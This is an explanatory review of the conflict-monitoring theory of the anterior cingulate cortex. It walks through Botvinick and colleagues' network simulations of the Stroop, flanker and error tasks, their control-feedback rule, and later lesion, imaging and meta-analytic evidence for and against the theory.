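The conflicting word more than doubles the energy, even though "red" is still clearly the stronger response. A matching word makes little difference, because it strengthens a response that has no serious competitor.

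Brain-imaging studies had been finding more ACC activity on incongruent trials since 1990, so the simulation reproduced a known result. The model also predicts more conflict when control is weak. If a weaker instruction lowers the ink's input to 1.5 and lets the word's input rise to 1.5, both responses settle at 0.58 and the energy rises to 0.68.

Carter and several of the same colleagues tested this in 2000 by varying how often incongruent trials occurred. When such trials are common, people concentrate harder on the ink color and the word interferes less. As predicted, the ACC was more active on incongruent trials when they were rare. However, the experiment changed control only indirectly, and rare trials are also less expected.

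#### Completing a word

People also show ACC activity when a task has several acceptable answers and no strong habit to overcome, for instance when they name a use for an object or complete a word from its first letters. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that the possible answers compete with one another.

They tested this on a model of word reading that McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981. Its three layers of units represent line segments, letters in each of four positions, and four-letter words. Units for compatible letters and words excite each other, and all the word units inhibit one another. When only the first two letters are present, the network fills in the rest and settles on a word.

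The researchers chose 20 words at random, presented each one either whole or as its first two letters, and measured the energy among the word units. A whole word caused only a brief rise in energy. "FISH" may slightly activate the unit for "FIST", but its four letters together support "FISH" far more strongly. The first two letters caused a much higher and longer rise, because "FI" activates the units for "FISH", "FIND", "FINE" and "FIRE" together.

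Some of these runs ended in a tie between two words, which could have inflated the result. Botvinick and colleagues removed the ties by adding inhibition between letters, and the difference remained.

The model predicts less conflict when one answer is much stronger than the others. Two imaging studies of a related task, in which people respond to a noun with a verb, support this. Thompson-Schill and colleagues (1997) found more ACC activity for nouns that had no single dominant verb. Barch and colleagues (2000) replicated this result and also found more activity when people gave a weakly associated verb, such as "hear" for "bell", than when they gave a strongly associated one, such as "ring".

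Energy therefore doesn't distinguish between a right answer competing with a wrong one and several right answers competing with each other. On this measure, "FISH" and "FIND" conflict just as "red" and "green" do.

Conflict does not require a choice between two actions. Jones and colleagues studied three tasks, each with two kinds of stimulus. In one, people pressed a different button for each kind. In the other two, they pressed a button for one kind and did nothing for the other. The stimulus that required a press was common in one of these tasks and rare in the other. An earlier imaging study had found that the ACC was more active for rare stimuli in all three tasks.

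ACC activity was higher for rare stimuli in all three tasks, which was a puzzle for the conflict theory because two of the tasks have only one response. Jones and colleagues added two competing decision units before the response units, so that a decision to press could conflict with a decision not to. They also made the network sensitive to the preceding stimuli, which strengthened the common choice. With these changes, conflict in the network was also higher for rare stimuli in all three tasks.

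#### Errors

The third simulation concerned mistakes in the flanker task, which Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced in 1974. A person sees five letters and presses one button if the middle letter is S and another if it is H. People are slower and less accurate when the surrounding letters, the flankers, call for the other button, as in SSHSS.

When people make a mistake in such a task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage called the error-related negativity. It begins at about the moment of the wrong response and peaks roughly a tenth of a second later. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) reviews evidence that its most likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Many researchers thought the signal came from a process that compares the actual response with the intended one.

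Botvinick and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation in Servan-Schreiber's model of the flanker task. The model has letter units for the centre and the two sides, three attention units for the same positions, and two competing response units. The central attention unit turns on before the letters appear. Random noise changes every unit's activity on each cycle, so the network sometimes gives the wrong answer.

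Over 500 trials, energy was higher and lasted longer on errors than on correct responses. It began to rise just before the wrong response and peaked shortly after it because of how the model makes mistakes. Before the letters appear, noise may give the wrong response a head start, which carries it over the threshold before the letters have had their full effect. The letters remain in view and continue to activate the correct response, so both responses are active for a short time after the mistake.

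People seem to do something similar. Yeung and colleagues describe studies by Rabbitt in which people often corrected a mistake within 20 milliseconds, too soon for them to have started working out the right answer after the mistake. In 1999, Gehring and Fencsik recorded muscle activity in both hands and found that the wrong movement and its correction typically overlapped, and that the error-related negativity occurred during the overlap.

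Critics objected that correct responses on incongruent trials also involve conflict but are not typically followed by the voltage seen after errors. In the model, however, conflict on correct trials comes almost entirely before the response, because the correct answer can reach the threshold only after it has largely overcome its competitor. Yeung and colleagues concluded that the critics had looked for the signal too late. They proposed that an earlier voltage, the N2, reflects conflict on correct trials, and a new experiment confirmed their predictions.

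A second objection was that mistakes on congruent trials can produce a larger error-related negativity than mistakes on incongruent ones, even though incongruent trials should involve more conflict. Yeung and colleagues found that their model was also consistent with this result. Conflict after a mistake depends on how strongly the letters support the correct response, and on a congruent trial the flankers support it along with the middle letter.

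### One brain region for errors and conflict

If the ACC responds to conflict, the same part of it should be active during mistakes and during correct responses that face strong competition. Botvinick and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Carter and colleagues tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

Thirteen people watched letters appear one at a time in pairs. They pressed a target key when an X followed an A and another key for every other pair. A-X pairs made up 70 percent of the total, and the other three types made up 10 percent each, so people expected an X after an A and tended to press the target key when they saw an X. They had to override the expectation when a different letter followed an A, and the tendency to press the target key when an X followed a letter other than A. Pairs with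 neither an A nor an X produced little competition. In half of the blocks, the experimenters removed 90 percent of the pixels from the letters, which raised the error rate from 2.5 to about 30 percent.

The ACC became more active on errors. On correct trials, it was more active for the two high-competition pairs than for the others. The researchers had divided the region in advance into 39 small volumes. Eleven of these responded to competition, and ten of those also responded to errors. Several other frontal areas responded to errors but not to competition.

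The region was also active when people made no mistakes, which is difficult to explain if it only detects mistakes. The overlap between its responses to errors and to competition fits the idea of a single response to conflict, but does not prove it. Each small volume measured by the scanner contains many neurons, so separate groups of them could respond to errors and to competition. The scanner also recorded an image only every 2.5 seconds, too slowly to show whether the conflict came before the response on correct trials and after it on errors, as the model predicts.

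### A network that uses entropy to decide when to answer

Recurrent networks can produce Stroop interference without task-demand units or a conflict monitor. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* describes such a model, made of two self-organizing maps with 400 units each. A self-organizing map is a grid of units trained so that neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. One map represents 16 colours by their red, green and blue values, and the other represents the colours' Spanish names by how they sound.

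Within a map, nearby units excite each other and all units inhibit each other:

new activation = 0.8 × old activation + 0.1 × (excitation − inhibition)

Over many steps, these connections concentrate the activity in one group of similar units. To simulate colour naming, the researchers present a colour to the colour map and either a matching word, a conflicting word or no word to the word map. Activation also passes from the colour map to the word map, which must settle on a name.

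On each step, the program adds up the activity in the word map that belongs to each of the 16 names, treats the totals as probabilities and calculates their entropy, which would be 4 bits if all the names were equally likely. When the entropy falls below 1 bit, the network stops and gives the most likely name as its answer. Unlike Berlyne's measure, this one ignores how active the units are overall, so it measures uncertainty more than conflict. But it determines when the network stops, whereas the energy in the first simulations by Botvinick and colleagues does not affect how they run.

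The network named every colour correctly when the word matched, 87.5 percent when there was no word and 83 percent when the word conflicted. When it answered correctly, it took about 36 fewer steps with a matching word than with no word, and about 19 more with a conflicting word. People show the same order across the three conditions, but their interference from conflicting words is much larger than their facilitation from matching ones.

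The paper presents the interference as a side effect of responding efficiently. When the modellers strengthened the word input, naming generally became faster but errors on incongruent trials increased. They chose a strength of 0.45 using a score that gave equal weight to errors on incongruent trials, response times on those trials and response times on congruent trials. They suggest that the words people encounter while naming things outside the laboratory may match those things more often than they conflict with them, so using the words would help on average.

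The argument is plausible, but the simulation doesn't establish it. The modellers chose the equal weights and did not measure how often words match in ordinary life. A different balance could favour a weaker word input, which would reduce interference. The word's influence also has a different source in this model than in the 1990 network. The word goes directly into the map that produces the answer, while the colour reaches it through another map, so the word has an advantage without extra reading practice. The modellers simulated only colour naming, so they did not test whether this arrangement also explains why ink colour hardly affects reading.

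## How does detected conflict strengthen control?

In their second set of simulations, Botvinick and colleagues connected the conflict monitor to the units that carry the instruction, so that conflict on one trial changes the strength of control on the next. To explain control without assuming a little man in the head who just knows when to step in, this connection has to engage control, adjust it while a person works, and let it fade when the task becomes easy.

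People can't always tell in advance how much control a task will need. In the Stroop task, interference is greatest on the first trial or two of a block, which suggests that people find out how hard the task is by attempting it. Many theories hold that control exists to keep processes from interfering with one another, so conflict between them is a plausible sign that control is too weak.

Berlyne had already suggested that conflict leads people to adjust what they attend to. Some later computer models also used conflict to trigger control, mostly to solve a design problem. In 1992, for example, Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, its output always formed a single bell-shaped hump. At a fork, both paths activated the output, which distorted the hump. The system measured this distortion and, when it was large, requested steering guidance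 from outside the network.

### The feedback rule

Botvinick and colleagues calculate the control for each trial from the control and the conflict on the trial before:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

Here t counts trials, not processing cycles. C(t) is the control value on trial t, and E(t) is the energy among the response units, which the first simulations used to measure conflict. In two of the three new simulations, E(t) is the energy summed over the whole trial. In the Stroop simulation, it is the energy at the moment of response.

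The expression αE(t) + β converts energy into a level of control. The constant α sets how much the level changes with conflict, and β sets the level when there is no conflict. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old control carries over. The new control value is therefore a weighted average of the old value and the level computed from the latest conflict.

Suppose that λ is 0.5, α is 4, β is 0 and control starts at 1. These values are invented for illustration. A trial with an energy of 0.5 calls for a control level of 2, so the next value is halfway between 1 and 2:

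0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (4 × 0.5) = 1.5

If the energy on the next trial is only 0.1, control falls again:

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (4 × 0.1) = 0.95

The same amount of conflict can raise or lower control, depending on control's current level. If control had started at 3, a conflict energy of 0.5 would have lowered it to 2.5. Control therefore weakens by itself over a run of easy trials, so the rule needs no separate mechanism to reduce it.

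The loop adjusts control only between trials. After a trial ends, the program calculates the new control value and holds the resulting input steady throughout the next trial. If that trial is unexpectedly incongruent, mutual inhibition and the control already in place have to resolve the conflict without any further increase in control.

### Flankers, word frequency and mistakes

Botvinick and colleagues added this loop to models of three tasks in which people seem to adjust their control as they go along.

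#### After an incongruent trial

Gratton, Coles and Donchin reported the first pattern in 1992. They used the flanker task, in which people identify the middle letter of five, and found that the surrounding letters affected people less after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and researchers have since looked for it in vision-language models.

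After an incongruent trial, people became faster and more accurate on incongruent trials but slower and less accurate on congruent ones. A tighter focus on the middle letter explains both changes, because the flankers hinder the response on incongruent trials but help it on congruent ones. Greater alertness should have improved performance on both kinds of trial, and greater caution should have slowed responses on both.

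In the new version of the flanker model, the three attention units share a total input of 3. The control value sets the input to the middle unit, and the two side units split the rest equally. When control is 1, each unit receives 1. When control is 2, the middle unit receives 2 and each side unit receives 0.5. When control is at its maximum of 3, the side units receive nothing.

An incongruent trial produces more energy, which raises control and moves attention towards the middle for the next trial. In a random sequence with equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials, the model reproduced the improvement on incongruent trials and the poorer performance on congruent ones. Botvinick and colleagues reduced the noise in the original model to fit the human data more closely, but the pattern also appeared without this change.

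#### When incongruent trials are common

The second pattern builds up over a whole block of Stroop trials. Tzelgov, Henik and Berger (1992) varied the proportion of incongruent trials by adding neutral ones. The mix ranged from 37.5 percent incongruent, 37.5 percent congruent and 25 percent neutral trials to 12.5 percent incongruent, 12.5 percent congruent and 75 percent neutral. The word interfered less with colour naming when incongruent trials were more common, but the benefit of matching words did not change reliably.

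In the simulation, the control value sets the input to the colour-naming unit between 0.5 and 1. Frequent incongruent trials keep this input high, which limits the word's influence. The model reproduced the drop in interference and, like people, showed a much smaller change in facilitation. Usher and Cohen had obtained a similar result in 2000 by setting the activation of the task units directly. In the new model, the trials the network has just processed determine the level of control.

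The fitted α was 11.24, and β had a magnitude of 9.46. The loop works only if β is negative, because a positive value of that size would hold the colour-naming input at its maximum on every trial. With a negative β, a steady energy of about 0.89 at the moment of response gives the minimum input, and about 0.93 gives the maximum. A small change in conflict can therefore move control across its whole range.

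#### After a mistake

The third pattern comes from experiments that Laming published in 1968. People saw one line at a time and pressed a button to show which of two examples it resembled. Their mistakes were faster than their average correct response. On the trials just after a mistake they were slower and more accurate than usual, and over the next few trials they drifted back towards their averages.

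Control has a different role in this simulation, where it adjusts the balance between speed and accuracy. Usher and McClelland's 1995 model has two competing response units and a priming unit that excites both before the stimulus arrives. Strong priming brings both responses close to the threshold, so the network answers quickly, but random noise can more easily push the wrong response over the threshold. Weak priming makes the network slower and more accurate.

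Conflict therefore has to reduce the input to the priming unit. Botvinick and colleagues set α to −0.05 and β to 0.5, so the target priming is 0.5, its maximum, for a trial without conflict and 0.3 for a trial with a total energy of 4. Mistakes tend to produce a lot of energy, as in the first flanker simulation, so the network slows down after them even though no part of it compares its answer with the right one.

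With the same settings, the model also reproduced two other findings. Laming had found that people's response times were similar on neighbouring trials and less so on trials further apart. He explained this separately from the slowing after mistakes, but in the model both arise because every trial changes the priming a little, whether or not the answer is right. Gehring and colleagues had found in 1993 that people slowed down more after mistakes with a larger error-related negativity, the voltage that follows a wrong response. In the model, mistakes with more conflict led to slower responses on the next trial.

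The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt proposed in 1979 that people find the right speed by slowing down after each error. The conflict account predicts that they also slow down after a correct response to a difficult stimulus. Botvinick and colleagues suggested testing this by blurring some stimuli more than others.

#### How much the fits show

The following table compares the settings. The last column, calculated from λ, gives the number of trials it takes for a trial's influence on control to halve.

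| Task | What control adjusts | α | λ | Trials until influence halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker | Focus on the middle letter | 4.41 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stroop | Input to the colour-naming unit | 11.24 | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| Line judgement | Readiness to respond | −0.05 | 0.75 | 2.4 |

The first set of simulations had no adjustable settings, but this set has three for each task. Botvinick and colleagues also reduced some weights in the Stroop model from 4 to 3 to improve the fit. They report that the general patterns did not depend on exact values, so the results are unlikely to be accidents of tuning. The simulations show that one kind of loop can produce all three patterns, but not that people use it. The simulation of mistakes is the strongest of the three, because one set of values had to reproduce several findings.

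The differences in λ are harder to interpret. In the Stroop simulation, a single trial moves control only a twentieth of the way towards the level set by that trial's conflict. That fits an effect that builds up over a block, but it makes a large change from one trial to the next unlikely. People show both kinds of change in the Stroop task, and the theory doesn't explain what sets the speed of adjustment.

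### What the monitor tells the controller

In all three models, the monitor affects only how strong control is. Botvinick and colleagues decided beforehand whether control would act on colour naming, the middle letter or readiness to respond, and they assumed that people get this information from the task instructions. A rise in energy can strengthen the colour-naming unit, but it can't determine that colour naming is the task. The loop therefore only partly removes the need for a little man in the head, because it explains when control should grow stronger but not how the target of control is chosen.

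A monitor could in principle show which responses were competing if it had separate units to detect conflict between particular pairs of responses. At the other extreme, a single unit that responded to conflict anywhere in the system would show only that some conflict had occurred. Botvinick and colleagues had no data that could distinguish between these possibilities.

They did suggest a simple way for the brain to calculate conflict. If incompatible units all excite a shared pool of inhibitory units, the pool will be more active when two of the incompatible units are on than when only one is. The ACC could then track conflict from the pool's activity, without multiplying any activations.

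The ACC has the connections that the theory requires. It has strong links with the prefrontal cortex, which researchers widely regard as the region that exerts control. It also influences the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that affects attention across much of the brain. Either route could carry a signal to strengthen control, but a connection alone doesn't show what signal it carries.

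### A prediction about the ACC

The feedback loop implies that the ACC should be less active on an incongruent trial that follows another incongruent trial than on one that follows a congruent trial. The earlier conflict has already strengthened control, so the second incongruent stimulus produces less conflict.

The invented values from the worked example show the effect. We now assume that energy is 0.7 − 0.2C on an incongruent trial, so it falls as control (C) rises, and always 0.1 on a congruent trial.

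| Trial | Type | Control during the trial | Energy | Control for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incongruent | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Incongruent | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.55 |
| 3 | Congruent | 1.55 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 4 | Incongruent | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.50 |

Trials 2 and 4 have the same kind of stimulus, but the energy is 0.40 after an incongruent trial and 0.51 after a congruent one. If every trial were incongruent, control would level off at about 1.56, because stronger control reduces the conflict that raises it.

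The conflict theory predicts that, on incongruent trials, the ACC is most active when selection is weak and the distracting flankers or word affect processing. An influential rival theory held that the ACC itself carries out "selection-for-action", directing attention to the objects that should guide a response, and therefore predicts the most activity when selection is strong.

Botvinick, Nystrom and colleagues compared the two theories in *Conflict monitoring versus selection-for-action in anterior cingulate cortex* (1999). They scanned people with fMRI during a flanker task that mixed congruent and incongruent trials. The ACC was more active on incongruent trials that followed congruent ones, where conflict was high and selection was weak. One sentence about this experiment in the 2001 paper reverses the trial order, but that would contradict both conflict-monitoring theory and the 1999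 paper's conclusion.

Carter, Macdonald and colleagues (2000) tested the same rival theory in *Parsing executive processes*, using the Stroop experiment with rare and common incongruent trials. The ACC was more active when control was weak, so they concluded that it evaluates how processing is going and does not itself reduce the conflict.

Both experiments support the claim that the ACC responds to conflict. They provide less direct evidence about the other half of the loop, in which ACC activity strengthens later control.

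### Does ACC activity predict what happens next?

Kerns, Cohen and colleagues (2004) tested whether detected conflict strengthens control in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*. They also had to answer a recent objection from Ulrich Mayr and colleagues that conflict adaptation in the flanker task might come from repeated stimuli.

With two letters, the flanker task has only two incongruent displays, SSHSS and HHSHH. If both are equally common, half of the incongruent trials that follow an incongruent trial repeat the previous display, while those that follow a congruent trial never do. People respond faster to a display they have just seen, so they could appear to adapt to conflict without changing their control.

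Kerns and colleagues used the Stroop task, which has fewer repetitions, and analysed only trials on which both the colour and the word differed from the previous trial. Twenty-three people named ink colours in a scanner, with a new stimulus every 3 seconds. They took 56 milliseconds longer on incongruent trials after a congruent trial than after an incongruent one. On congruent trials, the type of the preceding trial made a difference of only 1.4 milliseconds, which was not statistically reliable. The researchers' explanation was that matching words help people little in the Stroop task, so stronger control can reduce that help only slightly.

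As the theory predicts, the ACC was less active on incongruent trials that followed another incongruent trial. This finding agrees with the 1999 result, and it comes from a different task without the repetitions.

To test whether ACC activity predicts later behaviour, the researchers divided pairs of successive incongruent trials by how fast the person responded on the second trial. The ACC had been more active on the first trial when the second response was fast. When the second trial was congruent, high ACC activity came before slow responses, as expected if people were paying less attention to the word. General alertness doesn't explain this pattern, because it should have led to fast responses on congruent trials too. Greater ACC activity on a mistake also preceded more slowing on the next trial.

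As expected, an area in the right prefrontal cortex was more active on the trials with the largest adjustments after conflict. The more active the ACC had been on a conflict trial or a mistake, the more active this area was on the next trial. The relationship remained after the researchers removed the variation both regions shared with an area in the left temporal lobe that also responded to the task. A general rise and fall in brain activity therefore probably doesn't explain it.

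The feedback loop would produce this order of events, but the evidence is still correlational. Kerns and colleagues acknowledged that another region could have influenced both the ACC and the prefrontal cortex. They also could not identify how conflict in the ACC would recruit control. They favoured the view that the ACC's signal strengthens what the prefrontal cortex already represents. This would match the models, in which the monitor changes the strength of an instruction but not its content.

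Interfering with the ACC would test cause and effect more directly. Botvinick and colleagues predicted that recent damage to the region should reduce conflict adaptation, the effect of frequent incongruent trials, and slowing after mistakes. Electrically stimulating cells that respond to conflict should instead make an animal more focused or more cautious, even when the task has produced no conflict.

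## How well has the conflict-monitoring theory held up?

The conflict-monitoring theory is still influential, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked when Kerns and colleagues published their results in 2004. Some people with a damaged anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) adjust their control normally. Repeated stimuli and learned pairings of words and colours explain part of conflict adaptation, although much of it remains when experimenters remove both. Researchers also disagree about whether the ACC responds to conflict or to something that usually comes with it, such as a slower response.

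### Damage to the ACC

Botvinick and colleagues predicted that recent damage to the ACC would reduce conflict adaptation and the slowing that follows mistakes, but most of the lesion evidence goes against this prediction. Fellows and Farah tested patients with ACC damage in 2005. According to *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts*, a brain-imaging paper, the patients adjusted normally to changes in conflict in both a Stroop task and a go/no-go task, where people respond to one stimulus and hold back for another. A later study found the same with the flanker task, and in other studies patients with extensive ACC damage still slowed after mistakes.

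Either the ACC plays no part in these adjustments, or other regions can also produce them. The imaging paper somewhat supports the second possibility. When people had to stop a response they had prepared, stronger ACC activity was followed by stronger prefrontal activity, much as Kerns and colleagues had found. But other regions that responded to conflict showed the same relationship, and their influence did not seem to pass through the ACC.

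Sheth, Mian and colleagues (2012), in *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation*, tested patients before and after a cingulotomy, an operation in which surgeons destroy a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex. As the theory predicts, the patients showed conflict adaptation before the operation but not after it. This looked like strong evidence because the researchers could compare the same people with and without the damage.

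But the patients had also done the task before. Van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015), in *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, gave the same test to people before and after a dummy treatment, and their conflict adaptation also disappeared, without any surgery. The operation may still have had an effect, but the original comparison can't separate it from the effect of practice.

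The largest of these tests is Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues' *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (2024), which studied 176 patients with injuries to particular parts of the brain. Strokes and tumours tend to damage neighbouring areas together, so a region can look important only because it lies next to one that is. The researchers used a statistical method that separates the typical shapes of the injuries from their effects on behaviour. They found that Stroop performance depended on the outer side of the left frontal lobe, and found no dependence on the ACC.

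The researchers checked whether they had found no effect only because too few patients had damage in the right place. They applied the same method to a task in which patients listed words beginning with a given letter. Performance on that task did depend on the medial frontal lobe, including the ACC, so the sample could reveal such an effect. They also compared predictions of the patients' Stroop scores, using a measure on which lower is better. Predictions based on damage to the left lateral area scored 6.37, and those based on damage to the ACC scored 12.16. Using both gave a score of 13.27, so adding information about the ACC made the predictions worse.

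Earlier, smaller studies had disagreed. Among 15 patients with cingulotomies on both sides, those with larger ACC lesions did worse on the Stroop task, and a study of 63 patients also linked performance to the ACC. Another study found no reliable difference between 16 patients with ACC lesions and 15 without.

Cipolotti and colleagues measured overall performance, whereas the theory mainly explains changes from one trial to the next. They argue that damage to a conflict detector should impair overall performance too. The 2001 Stroop simulation partly supports them. If its monitoring unit were stuck at zero, the input to the colour-naming unit would fall to its minimum of 0.5, and conflicting words would interfere more. How much this would impair a real patient depends on how much control the person can sustain from the instructions alone, which the theory doesn't specify. Cipolotti and colleagues'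 study is strong evidence that people can do the Stroop task without an intact ACC, but weaker evidence about small adjustments between trials.

### Repeated stimuli and learned pairings

Conflict adaptation could also arise without any response to conflict. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* recounts a 2003 flanker experiment with arrows, in which Mayr and colleagues found conflict adaptation only when the display repeated. They based their objection about repeated stimuli on this experiment. In the conflict theory, control depends on the amount of conflict, so an incongruent trial should strengthen control whether or not the next trial looks the same.

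Kerns and colleagues still found the effect after excluding repetitions from their Stroop analysis, but this does not control for what people learn about the stimuli. Schmidt (2018), in *Evidence against conflict monitoring and adaptation*, argues that people learn which colour usually goes with each word and use the word to anticipate the answer. Suppose an experiment has four colours and half the trials are congruent. The word "blue" then appears in blue ink half the time, rather than the quarter expected by chance, and in each of the other colours a sixth of the time, so the word helps people predict the colour.

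This learning can produce a pattern that looks like conflict adaptation. Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect*, explain that a learned pairing has more influence just after a trial that matched it. In the example, congruent trials match the usual pairing, so the word has more influence after a congruent trial than after an incongruent one, whether or not anything in the brain has measured conflict.

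Making all the pairings equally common creates another problem, because with four colours 75 percent of trials are then incongruent. Experimenters can solve this by alternating between two separate sets of stimuli. For example, odd trials might use only red and green, and even trials only blue and yellow. Each word then appears equally often in its own colour and in the other colour of its set, so half the trials are congruent, and no word or colour can repeat from one trial to the next.

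Conflict adaptation often survives in such experiments. Schmidt describes a 2014 study in which he and Daniel Weissman alternated left and right arrows with up and down arrows. They found a strong effect when the distracting arrow came before the target, but none in the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks. Other groups found small effects in those two tasks. In *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014) reported strong evidence for conflict adaptation in three tasks they had redesigned to exclude the known effects of memory.

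Lee and colleagues combined 311 experiments from 146 publications, all with equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials. They measured conflict adaptation with Hedges' g, which compares the size of an effect with how much it varies from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Type of experiment | Number of experiments | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
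| Stimuli could repeat | 55 | 1.28 | 1.09–1.48 |
| Repetition and learned pairings minimised | 99 | 0.95 | 0.82–1.07 |
| Two tasks mixed, effect within one task | 11 | 1.54 | 0.95–2.13 |
| Two tasks mixed, effect of one task on the other | 19 | 0.28 | 0.15–0.40 |

The controls reduced the average effect by about a quarter, but it remained large. The exact figure is uncertain because results varied widely between experiments and one test showed signs that small studies with negative results had gone unpublished. A second method detected no missing studies.

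Conflict in one task had only a small effect on control in another. The effect should have been larger if the monitor raised general alertness. In the 2001 models, however, the monitor strengthens the instruction for the current task, so control need not improve in other tasks.

### What explains the adaptation that remains?

*The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0* and similar studies show that memory for stimuli and responses doesn't fully explain the congruency sequence effect. *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects*, a 2014 review, points out that this doesn't make conflict monitoring the right explanation. Researchers had often attributed the rest of the effect to conflict monitoring by default, without testing a prediction that only this theory makes.

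In some of the controlled experiments, interference reversed after an incongruent trial, so that people responded faster to incongruent stimuli than to congruent ones. This is awkward for the theory because more control can't produce a reversal. In the flanker model, the units for the side letters receive nothing when control is at its maximum, so the side letters stop influencing the response but can't help the opposite one. *Contrasting cognitive control in the Simon and spatial Stroop tasks* reported such a reversal in 2026 in the Simon task, where people respond to one feature of a stimulus and ignore its position.

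Schmidt suggests that people may expect the relationship between distractor and target to stay the same. After an incongruent trial, someone who sees a distracting arrow pointing left may get ready to press right. If the target points right, the response is fast even though the trial is incongruent, and no change in attention is needed to explain it. However, the 2014 review found that expectations affected conflict adaptation only when experimenters induced them strongly, for example with cues, and concluded that they were probably not the usual cause.

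Learned pairings could also explain the effect of frequent incongruent trials. In most experiments, a list with many congruent trials also has many trials on which the word predicts the colour. Hazeltine and Mordkoff separated the two in 2014 by varying how often particular word-colour pairs appeared. According to Schmidt, people responded faster to common pairs, and the proportion of congruent trials made no further difference.

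The simplest form of this objection does not apply to the experiment by Tzelgov, Henik and Berger that Botvinick and colleagues simulated. Congruent and incongruent trials were equally common in every list, so the colour word predicted the ink colour equally well in all of them.

Other experiments point to timing. People who mostly see easy trials settle into a fast rhythm, which prepares them to respond quickly on congruent trials but helps less on incongruent ones. In 2017 Schmidt added a square to some stimuli and told people to wait until it disappeared, so that a mostly congruent list and a mostly incongruent list had the same pace. The difference in interference between the lists vanished, but the difference returned when the squares appeared only briefly and the pace still differed. This result is hard to explain if the amount of conflict sets the level of control, unless waiting disrupts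 the monitor, which Schmidt acknowledges is possible.

Defenders of the theory have replied that people adapt to conflict only when nothing easier works. On Julie Bugg's "last resort" view, someone who can predict the colour from the word will do that instead of trying to ignore the word. Braem and colleagues recommended in 2019 that experimenters design their lists to rule out such shortcuts. *A spatial version of the Stroop task* reported in 2024 that some signs of conflict-driven control appeared even without this precaution, though in one of its experiments they appeared only in errors, not in response times. Learned pairings had a large effect on response times and may have hidden signs of control there.

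Schmidt replies that the last-resort view undermines most of the evidence that made the theory popular. If people don't adapt to conflict when they can use learned pairings, then the early experiments, nearly all of which allowed such learning, can't have measured adaptation to conflict. The same goes for many imaging studies that linked this adaptation to the ACC. For example, Grandjean and colleagues found that learned pairings explained ACC activity that had seemed to reflect the proportion of congruent trials. But a 2016 study by Weissman, Hawks and Egner found that control may contribute more when stimuli can repeat, which contradicts the last-resort view.

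Schmidt thinks the burden of proof lies with supporters of conflict monitoring, because people certainly learn pairings and rhythms, whether or not they also monitor conflict. He does not claim to have disproved the theory. His demand for proof is fair for the ordinary Stroop task, where the controlled effects are small and inconsistent. The large effects in tasks where the distractor comes first are harder to dismiss, but the reversals also tend to come from those tasks.

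### Conflict or time on task?

Grinband and colleagues raised another objection in 2011, about how to interpret brain scans. Incongruent trials take longer than congruent ones, and activity in the medial frontal lobe rises with response time. Because fMRI adds up activity over several seconds, a region that is simply active for as long as the person is working on the task will look more active on incongruent trials.

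Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, tested the theory by scanning twenty-four people during two tasks. One task had competing responses, as the Stroop task does, and the other had only one possible response, so competition between responses could not explain its slow trials. They concluded that the extra activity on incongruent trials was more consistent with time on task than with conflict.

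Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied to Grinband and colleagues in 2011. According to Schmidt's summary, part of their argument was that conflict and response time rise together. If conflict slows responses, an analysis that removes everything related to response time will also remove much of the conflict.

The models make the two explanations even harder to separate. In the two-response network described earlier, energy settles at 0.26 rather than zero when the ink is the only input, because the losing response stays slightly active. If a monitor adds up this energy over a trial, its total will be larger on slower trials, with or without a conflicting word. The theory would therefore predict a link between ACC activity and response time. But it also predicts that when two trials last equally long, the one with more conflict should produce more activity.

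Eye-movement experiments give some support to that second prediction. Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues (2015), in *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict*, had people make eye movements towards or away from what a cue suggested, and found conflict-related activity that did not depend on time on task. Their result may not apply to tasks with key presses or speech. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects*, a 2024 study that used both scans and electrodes, still treats response time as something researchers must account for before attributing medial frontal activity to conflict.

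### Recordings from single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain can show whether the same cells respond to different kinds of conflict, which scans can't. Sheth and colleagues recorded from neurons in the human ACC and found that these neurons encode how demanding a trial is. Van Steenbergen and colleagues accept this finding and dispute only the study's conclusion about surgery.

Botvinick and colleagues left open whether the brain has one general signal for conflict or separate signals for conflict between particular responses. *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring representations* reports evidence for both, from recordings of single neurons in the human medial frontal cortex during two tasks with three types of conflict. As a population, the neurons represented conflict in a way that generalised across the tasks, but their activity also differed by task. Such a population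 could signal to the rest of the brain that control is too weak, as the 2001 models do, but unlike those models it could also help determine which kind of control to strengthen.

*Cognitive Control*, a 2024 review, describes a study that used a different method and got a different result. The researchers recorded electrical activity from inside the skull during three conflict tasks. They could tell congruent from incongruent trials within each task, but the signal that separated them in one task did not separate them in the others. Electrodes of this kind pick up many neurons at once, so they may miss a general signal that only some cells carry. The tasks also differed from those in the earlier work.

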